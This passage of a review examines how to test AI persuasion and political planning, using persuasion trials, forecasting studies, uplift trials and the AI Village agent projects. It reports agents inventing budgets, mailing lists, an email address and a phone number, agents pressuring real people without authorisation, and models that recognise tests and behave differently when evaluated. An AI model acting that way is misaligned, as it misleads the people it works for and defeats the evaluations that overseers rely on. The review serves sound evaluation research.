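Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a persuasive chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

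The versions of the AI system that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that won most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so this result alone doesn't show that the effects are unrelated. The second experiment, which compared strategies, gives stronger evidence. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to win signatures. It raised signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. A group that needs people to act could therefore choose the wrong AI system if it tested only how well each one changes opinions.

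An exploratory analysis found that the chats changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, and won signatures mainly among people who already did. This is useful for planning, because a group should approach different people depending on whether it wants to change opinions or collect signatures. But the researchers worked this out from the results, and the experiments did not test whether a model could have done so.

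Outside a paid survey, the main difficulty may be getting people to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on two survey experiments that estimated the cost of chatbot persuasion at $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but found that traditional methods currently scale better.

### Many ideas, one trial

In a megastudy, researchers test many interventions at once on one large sample, with the same control group and outcome measures. This lets them rank interventions that would be hard to compare across separate trials. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, a preregistration from April 2026, describes one such study.

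The best-known political example is *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2024), which tested treatments designed by academics and practitioners on 32,059 Americans. Most were short videos, messages and exercises. Many reduced hostility between Democrats and Republicans, and several also reduced support for undemocratic practices, but the most effective treatments differed between the two goals. Those that reduced hostility most showed likeable people with different political beliefs or stressed an identity that both sides share. Support for undemocratic practices fell most when treatments corrected false beliefs about the other side's views or warned of democratic collapse.

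A megastudy tests entrants' ability to come up with an intervention themselves, which conversations with a fixed prompt do not. AI systems could enter on the same terms as people, each receiving the goal, the time limit and the format and submitting an idea. The researchers would test these ideas alongside the human entries without telling participants who had written which.

The comparison would be fair only if AI systems and human teams submitted the same number of entries. Split evenly among 25 treatments and a control group, the Voelkel sample would put about 1,230 people in each. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, each group's average has a standard error of 25/√1,230, or about 0.7 points. Even if all 25 ideas were equally good, luck alone would typically put the top one about 1.4 points above their average. With 100 entries and groups of the same size,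 that margin grows to about 1.8 points, so an AI system that can write hundreds of ideas would have an advantage unrelated to their quality. Comparing average scores, or testing the winners again on new people, would correct for this.

Researchers have already scored AI-written and human-written material on the same scale. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, messages from language models moved support for a policy by roughly 2 to 4 points out of 100, about as much as messages by laypeople. Laypeople are easier to match than the academics and practitioners who enter megastudies. Voelkel and colleagues included a chatbot that corrected misperceptions about policy among the treatments they tested, but its human designers chose the approach and the AI system only delivered it.

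Megastudies can also measure more than opinions. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to public, political and financial advocacy on climate change. But an entry has to be something one person can read, watch or do in a few minutes, which rules out a plan whose third step depends on how an opponent responded to the second.

### Predicting an experiment's result

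An AI system that could predict the results of such trials could discard weak ideas without testing them. Predicting these results is closer to planning than ordinary forecasting is, because a randomised trial measures the difference an action makes.

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. Accuracy stayed high for studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended, so leakage is not the main explanation. In a second set of 15 megastudies, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of experts' pooled forecasts. Political practitioners were poor at predicting which messages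 would persuade, so matching experts is a modest achievement here.

GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, as Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology points out in a commentary. A planner could use such predictions to choose between two leaflets but not to decide whether either is worth printing. Bickley also notes that the model's predictions and human ones were more accurate combined than either were alone.

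The best evidence about recent models comes from Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). She gave models the plans that economists had registered before their trials and asked the models to predict the effects. To guard against leakage, she used only papers whose results first became public after a model's training data ended, and she gave the models no internet access. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

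GPT-6 Astra, the newest model she tested, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Half of its predictions fell within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. For a yes/no outcome that happens half the time, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so this is an error of about 2.7 points. Most of the effects were small, which makes an error of this size less impressive. Predicting the average effect from the other papers every time gives a median error of 0.082 standard deviations.

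Mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, allows a fairer comparison:

| Prediction, papers from May 2026 onward | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's error is about 39 per cent lower than that of the simple average. Part of the remaining error is noise in the trials themselves. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's error was 55 per cent lower. Most of the models' uncertainty estimates were also accurate. Each model gave ranges that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and for five of the six, the ranges contained it between 75 and 83 per cent of the time.

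These are the most encouraging results so far for anyone who hopes that AI systems can tell which actions work. The main reservation is that the questions tested may have been easier than the rest. An AI model wrote 14,103 questions from the registered plans, but Vivalt could match only a minority closely enough to a published result, and she acknowledges that well-documented trials may be the easiest to predict. Political outcomes may also be harder to predict than those of the average economic trial. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a system based on language models that predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78 per cent accuracy but had particular trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

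Trials also measure average effects over hundreds or thousands of people, for interventions that somebody else invented. Planners need to know how their own plan will affect particular people. The residents, for example, want to know how one concession will affect seven people, two of whom are looking for a way to stop them.

### Advice followed for months

Some researchers have tested whether people who receive AI advice achieve more than people who don't, a difference known as uplift. The nearest evidence comes from business. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya and gave a random half of them an adviser based on GPT-4. Those owners could ask it anything through WhatsApp. The trial ran from May to November 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI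 Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, and 80 per cent of the 640 owners had never used generative AI.

The researchers could not distinguish the average effect on revenues and profits from zero. But owners whose businesses had been doing well gained just over 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 3.5 per cent, which is hard to detect when businesses' takings vary a lot from month to month.

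Otis and colleagues found that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they picked and how they carried them out. Someone who graded only the advice would have given both groups the same mark. Similarly, given the same list of ten ideas, a former mayor might pick the two useful ones while a newcomer picks the two that annoy the council.

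GPT-4 is far behind current models, and better ones might give struggling owners advice that is harder to misuse. The split between strong and weak businesses is also less certain than the overall result, as findings about subgroups usually are. The study's design is more valuable than its numbers because it lets an AI system advise people on an open-ended problem for months, leaves the decisions to them, and compares the results with what would have happened without the advice. A political version would need many groups with comparable goals, and opponents who fight back. A Kenyan car wash faces only a mild form of such opposition, from nearby competitors.

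### Agents with a public goal

The AI Village, a project of AI Digest, gives AI agents a goal, a computer each and internet access, and lets the public watch them and talk to them in a group chat. Some of the goals depend on other people's choices. The agents decide whom to contact and in what order, which none of the trials above allowed.

In 2025, four AI agents set out to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* reports that 23 people came to the event in a San Francisco park. Over 26 days, the agents sent eight emails to venues. OpenAI's o3, which was in charge of finding a venue, invented a budget and later a mailing list of 93 people. The agents spent four days looking for the list, although visitors repeatedly told them it did not exist.

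People did much of the work. The AI Village staff told the agents to give up on venues and choose a park, and they supplied someone to film the event. A volunteer ran it on the day, and a visitor pointed out that the form for accepting invitations was broken. A grader who read only the plan would have missed most of what went wrong. The staff concluded that the agents generally had good ideas but varied in their ability to carry them out.

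The project has also set one goal twice, allowing a rough comparison. In spring 2025, agents raised $1,984 for charity. On 2 April 2026, the organisers asked a newer team, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to do the same. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports a total of $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the earlier sum. An AI model wrote this account, which carries a warning that it may contain mistakes. The agents built a 29-page campaign site and two games, and they started a YouTube channel after a supporter told GPT-5.4 that it was able to make one. For weeks they mistakenly believed that the record to beat was $232.

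The comparison doesn't establish that newer models are worse at raising money, because there was only one attempt each year, the novelty had probably worn off by 2026, and the staff that year introduced an approval step for unsolicited messages. No one knows how much either team would have raised with less human help. The older team did have basic problems. In *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*, a commentator recounts how Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a thank-you email to donors and then made up the address. The later campaign seems to have failed for a more political reason, since the agents produced plenty of material but few people outside the project saw it.

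### Consent, harm and real elections

An agent that can contact anyone may contact people who never agreed to take part. In some tests during 2026, agents put social pressure on real people without authorisation. The approval step in the AI Village reduces this risk but also makes the test less informative, because staff partly decide whom the agents approach.

The persuasion trials had stricter rules. Participants gave informed consent, and an ethics committee at Oxford approved the comparison with debaters and canvassers. The researchers debriefed everyone after the petition experiments. Consent was still incomplete because the participants who faced the debaters did not know whether they were talking to a person. Telling them might have changed the result, which is the usual defence of such concealment.

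Even a short chat carries some risk, because people may not notice false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had made things up. Researchers can correct false claims in a debriefing at the end of a survey, but not once a leaflet is circulating in a town. Hackenburg's team also withheld all but 24 of its transcripts, partly because transcripts labeled with their effects could help someone train a more persuasive model.

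Participants' consent isn't enough for trials in elections, because the result also binds people who were never asked. A trial large enough to give reliable results also changes more elections. If an AI system's plan raises the chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, a trial with 385 campaigns in each arm will change the result in about 38 towns. Researchers could help each side equally often, so that no party gains overall, but those towns would still have a different bus lane, budget or mayor because of the experiment.

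Campaigners try to change votes every day without anybody's permission, and councillors expect to be lobbied. The lack of permission is therefore less of a problem when a trial studies groups that would have campaigned anyway. Giving half of those groups an AI adviser, as Otis and colleagues did with businesses, changes less for a town than running a campaign that researchers invented. But some of the groups may still do worse with the advice, as the struggling businesses did.

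## How could a better test be built, and who should see it?

Few of the researchers proposing better tests were thinking about politics, but most of their ideas would apply to it. Some suggest richer simulations, others tests based on public records or real tasks, and others trials that compare people with and without AI. These proposals fix different faults, so a test designer could combine several.

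### Proposals for better tests

Allen and McDonald, who built the battery-company benchmark, want models in later simulations to play against one another or against people. A model would do well only if it anticipated and influenced what the other players did. It would also have to decide what information to look for and when to act. In a bus-lane simulation of this kind, the player would have to ask questions to learn that one council member usually votes with another.

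To stop models from memorising solutions, Allen and McDonald suggest that a program generate scenarios with random but balanced features, and that designers renew and disguise them from time to time. In the bus lane scenario, the program might change the budget, the number of council members and who follows whom. Keeping the versions equally hard would take work, because moving one secret alliance can make an easy version impossible.

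Le and colleagues check their tests against public records, and one of their cases shows how much those records can confirm. AI agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed, without seeing the other's proposal, that the two companies work together on a US programme that gives researchers computing power. Records confirm that Nvidia committed $30 million to the programme and Microsoft $20 million. But six firms had made parallel commitments, and the records contain no deal between these two. The agents correctly predicted that both companies would take part but not how that came about, which a strategist also needs to know.

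Official inquiries might fill some of that gap, since investigators can often question the people involved. Le and colleagues compared their labels for 11 governance failures with inquiries that had identified what went wrong. But inquiries mostly study failures, and investigators already know the outcome, so outcome bias may affect the findings a test would treat as correct.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving agents a few long real-world tasks and studying closely what they do. Three of the 18 authors are from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. In the team's first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed help once, when it could not find login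 details it had stored. The agent's logs also showed that it had made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a pass/fail score would have missed.

A political version might have an agent advise a residents' group for several months. Testers would struggle to decide which obstacles are incidental. If a councillor's assistant ignores the agent's emails, a person who phones the office for the agent may be fixing a technical problem or doing the political work that the test is meant to measure. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that such tests can't rank models cleanly, because results may vary more between runs than between models.

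Several researchers prefer a profile of scores to a single number. Allen and McDonald already report such a profile for the battery company. Shevlane and colleagues want a portfolio of tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that progress is visible before a model becomes dangerous. A profile for political planning might give separate scores for finding out what people want, inventing options and responding to opponents.

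With many scores, however, researchers can pick whichever one supports their conclusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers running uplift trials choose one main outcome before the trial starts. They can then use that outcome to decide whether AI helped and the other scores in the profile to help explain the result.

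### An illustration: the mock council

The following hypothetical design combines an uplift trial with a simulation played by people. Teams of three receive the same briefing about a town and its proposed bus lane. Some teams, chosen at random, are allowed to use an AI system. Seven people play the council members, and an eighth plays the shopkeepers' leader.

Each player has a private brief that sets out what the character wants and the least he or she would accept. One member's brief also names the colleague she follows. The organisers pay players more the closer the result comes to their brief, which gives them a reason to turn down a charming but useless offer. Each team's session takes a day:

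1. In the morning, the team writes a plan, and the organisers lock a copy.
2. Experts and an AI judge grade the plan without knowing whether the team had AI help.
3. In the afternoon, the team talks to the members while the shopkeepers lobby against the lane. The team may change its plan.
4. The council votes, and the organisers record the number of votes in favour.

The number of teams needed in each arm is roughly:

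*n* = 2(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the gain from AI divided by the standard deviation of the results. If the number of votes has a standard deviation of 1.2, a half-standard-deviation gain is 0.6 of a vote. Detecting it with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level takes 2 × 7.84 / 0.25, or about 63 teams per arm. If the organisers recorded only wins and losses, a comparable gain would be a rise in the win rate from 50 to 69 per cent, and they would need about 100 teams per arm.

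Counting votes has a drawback, because a team sure of four votes has no reason to pursue a fifth. The organisers should therefore also report the share of teams that won.

Following the guidelines for uplift trials would require a larger study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5 per cent significance level for new claims, because false positives can set bad precedents in a young field. It also recommends planning for a gain of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when earlier results don't suggest a figure.

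| Gain from AI, in standard deviations | Teams per arm, 5% level | Teams per arm, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 107 |
| 0.4 | 98 | 167 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 296 |

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for "description over power", meaning that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do instead of testing for a single yes-or-no effect. This is good advice for a pilot with a few teams, which could reveal that the briefs are confusing or that the AI users never ask about the shopkeepers. It is less convincing for the main trial, because detailed descriptions of a few wins could not show whether AI had helped.

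Even with 63 teams per arm, giving each team a new council would take 882 council players. If each council met six teams, 147 players would be enough, but some councils would be more agreeable than others. Giving every council three teams with AI and three without would stop those differences from favouring either arm. Players would also learn from one session to the next, so the organisers would have to randomise the order of the teams and vary the briefs.

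Teams in the control group might use AI secretly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that participants can turn to commercial AI tools "after hours", and that search engines increasingly include AI. Supervised one-day sessions with a prepared set of documents would prevent most of this. If a fifth of the control teams still used AI and got the full benefit, a gain of 0.5 standard deviations would be measured as 0.4, and the trial would need 98 teams per arm to detect it.

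### What the votes and grades would show

If the teams with AI won more votes, the trial would show that access to this system helped people like these in this game. That would be better evidence than a vote among simulated members, because human players can get bored, notice flattery or take offence. But the designer wrote the players' aims, and their dealings with one another end when the game does. A real councillor has to answer to voters and may remember for years that a campaigner misled her.

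The trial also could not test a campaign that lasts months. Because it would measure people and AI together, a weak result might mean either that the AI system gave poor advice or that the teams ignored good advice. A third arm, in which people simply carried out the AI system's instructions, would help separate these explanations.

AI might also help some teams more than others, as it did with the Kenyan business owners. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that detecting such a difference takes about four times the sample. Testing whether AI helps former councillors more than newcomers would therefore take roughly 250 teams per arm.

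The grades would help show whether graders can recognise a plan that will win, which most tests of written plans leave open. If the plans written with AI got much higher grades but no more votes, the graders would have rewarded something that did not matter to the council, perhaps fluent writing. Graders can also sometimes tell that a text was written by AI, so an editor might have to put all the plans into the same format before grading.

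The organisers should also check whether better-graded plans won more votes within each arm. If they pooled the arms, AI might raise both grades and votes and create a correlation even if graders couldn't tell one AI-assisted plan from another. With 63 plans in an arm, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.13, so the trial could detect a fairly strong relationship but could not distinguish a weak one from none. A weak relationship could mean either that the graders judged badly or that the afternoon's improvisation mattered more than the morning's plan.

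### Why a low score is hard to trust

A low score may mean that a model plans badly or that the testers failed to bring out its ability, as happened with the first prompts in the Diplomacy experiments. Besides better prompts, Shevlane and colleagues suggest extra training to reveal hidden capabilities. In the mock council, teams that had never used an AI system for planning would need practice first.

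Small budgets can also hold scores down. Kapoor and colleagues mention an Anthropic experiment that spent about $20,000 to have AI agents build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Nobody could afford to repeat that hundreds of times for a benchmark. But one expensive success shows only that a task is possible, so Kapoor and colleagues also recommend reporting how often a model succeeds on a given budget.

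Refusals can have an even larger effect. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's test of whether its models could plan and run a political influence operation on their own. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place, but without them Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half. An outside tester who could use only the public versions would have seen almost none of this ability. Anthropic adds that the models would still need substantial human direction. The announcement doesn't describe the individual tasks, so it is unclear how much they depended on strategy rather than on producing content.

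Refusals also change with company policy. During the 2024 elections, Anthropic prohibited campaigning, including promoting candidates and soliciting votes. In its 2026 tests, Anthropic counted requests to create campaign content as legitimate. A model's score on a campaign-planning test could rise after such a change even if its planning had not improved.

Testers can at least report refusals separately. Suppose a model refuses 40 tasks out of 100 and succeeds at 45 of the other 60. Its raw score is 45 per cent, and its success rate on the tasks it attempted is 75 per cent. Its true score could be anywhere from 45 to 85 per cent, depending on how many of the refused tasks it could have done. Only testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse would narrow that range.

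*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers give outside evaluators the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Evaluators could then check whether a failure came from a safety instruction or from a lack of ability.

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models are increasingly likely to identify certain tasks as evaluations and to behave differently than they would in ordinary use. A fictional town with seven neatly described councillors looks much like a test. More realistic material may reduce the problem, but testers can't be sure it is gone. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model might deliberately behave well during an evaluation, and cited this as a reason not to rely on behaviour alone.

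Low scores are therefore weaker evidence than high ones. If the teams with AI clearly win more votes on new scenarios, refusals and poor prompting can't explain the result. If they don't win more, the model may still be able to plan well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more generally that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a dangerous capability.

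### The dispute over publishing a test

A public test lets outsiders check its quality and lets policymakers compare results over time, but developers can also train for it. A commenter on *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, the post that announced the tracking website, asked why the site's makers were confident that careless companies would not "benchmaxx" it, meaning train their models to score highly. The commenter put the chance that companies would do this at about 73 per cent.

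A reply on behalf of the project gave three reasons for doubting it:

- Many of the tests cover abilities that are dangerous but not very profitable, so companies have little reason to train for them.
- Companies already train for the profitable ones.
- The website creates no benchmarks. It only collects scores from existing ones and connects them to possible routes to a takeover, so companies could train for those benchmarks with or without it.

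According to the reply, better-informed researchers, policymakers and citizens could also reduce the danger. The reply cited a graph in which public awareness of extinction risk rose from about 8 to 24 per cent, but described the balance of benefits and risks as not obvious.

TakeOverBench only tracks existing tests, which is a good defence of the website but would not apply to a new test. Anyone who published the mock council would be creating a target for AI developers. The argument about profit is also weaker here than for weapons, since companies, lobbyists and campaigns would all pay for a better political adviser.

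Allen and McDonald hope their benchmark will "track and catalyze" strategic ability, as earlier benchmarks did for coding. That aim is reasonable for business advice, but a safety researcher might see the same effect as a reason to keep a political test private.

A model trained on the test might learn the test without learning the skill, so that its score no longer means much. It might also learn the skill itself, which is a separate danger. Le and colleagues provide some evidence of the second. When they trained a small model on GPS-Bench's older cases, its score for predicting who gains and who loses from a policy rose from 0.604 to 0.716 on separate human-annotated cases. Shevlane and colleagues warn of both dangers, and note that test results and elicitation methods can also help people with bad intentions.

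Hidden scenarios mainly protect against the first danger, and the evidence that secrecy works is mixed. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied no longer reliably separated the best models. Private test sets did not clearly delay this, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Tests that experts assembled lasted longer. In computer simulations of 13 benchmarks, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* found that making all the tests private narrowed the gap between scores and real ability more on some benchmarks than on others, and widened it on three.

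### Restricted access and civic tests

A secret test is also hard to interpret. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) cites a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. Readers could not tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or detailed technical answers. The paper recommends publishing one example, which preserves much of the benefit of secrecy. The mock council's organisers could publish one complete retired scenario, with all its private briefs, and keep the current scenarios hidden.

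Another option is to use public tests first and closed ones only when they seem necessary. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an arrangement in which a high score on a cheap, open benchmark leads to closed testing by experts. This saves money, but a model that refuses political requests would score low on the benchmark, so experts might never test it.

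The findings can be disclosed even if the scenarios stay secret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out four levels of disclosure for outside reviews of AI developers: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary and a detailed report. A contract could let the developer block the findings but require it to disclose the review's purpose and dates. However, the developer might be most tempted to block the findings that the public most needs. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers could tell one another when a model passes a high threshold, without sharing detailed scores that might speed up competition.

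Restricting access also has a political drawback. If only AI companies and governments know which models plan well, they gain an advantage over the charities and opposition groups that might want to check their power. Forethought's warning about exclusive access gives some support to this objection. A reasonable compromise is to publish the design, an old scenario and the overall results, but withhold the current scenarios and the prompts that worked best. The *Singapore Consensus* makes a similar distinction. It treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but says that methods for eliciting more of those capabilities could be sensitive to share.

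Researchers could instead test civic tasks, such as helping residents campaign openly for a bus lane or helping a mediator find terms that shopkeepers and passengers can both accept. Models would probably refuse fewer of these requests, and charities could use the results directly. Existing tests of legitimate requests do not measure how effective the models' help is. For example, Anthropic gave its models 300 legitimate election-related requests and checked whether they complied, not whether their help would have won votes.

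The case against civic tests is that the skill they measure also serves harmful goals, so a public civic test could still become a training target for a dangerous ability. Civic tests would also leave out threats and deception, so they might underestimate what an unscrupulous user could achieve.

Defensive tasks are less directly useful to such a user. A test might ask a model to notice that ten letters from apparently independent shopkeepers all came from the same lobbyist. Spotting a scheme is easier to score than planning one, partly because the scheme already exists, but a model could become good at it without being able to win four votes on a council of seven.
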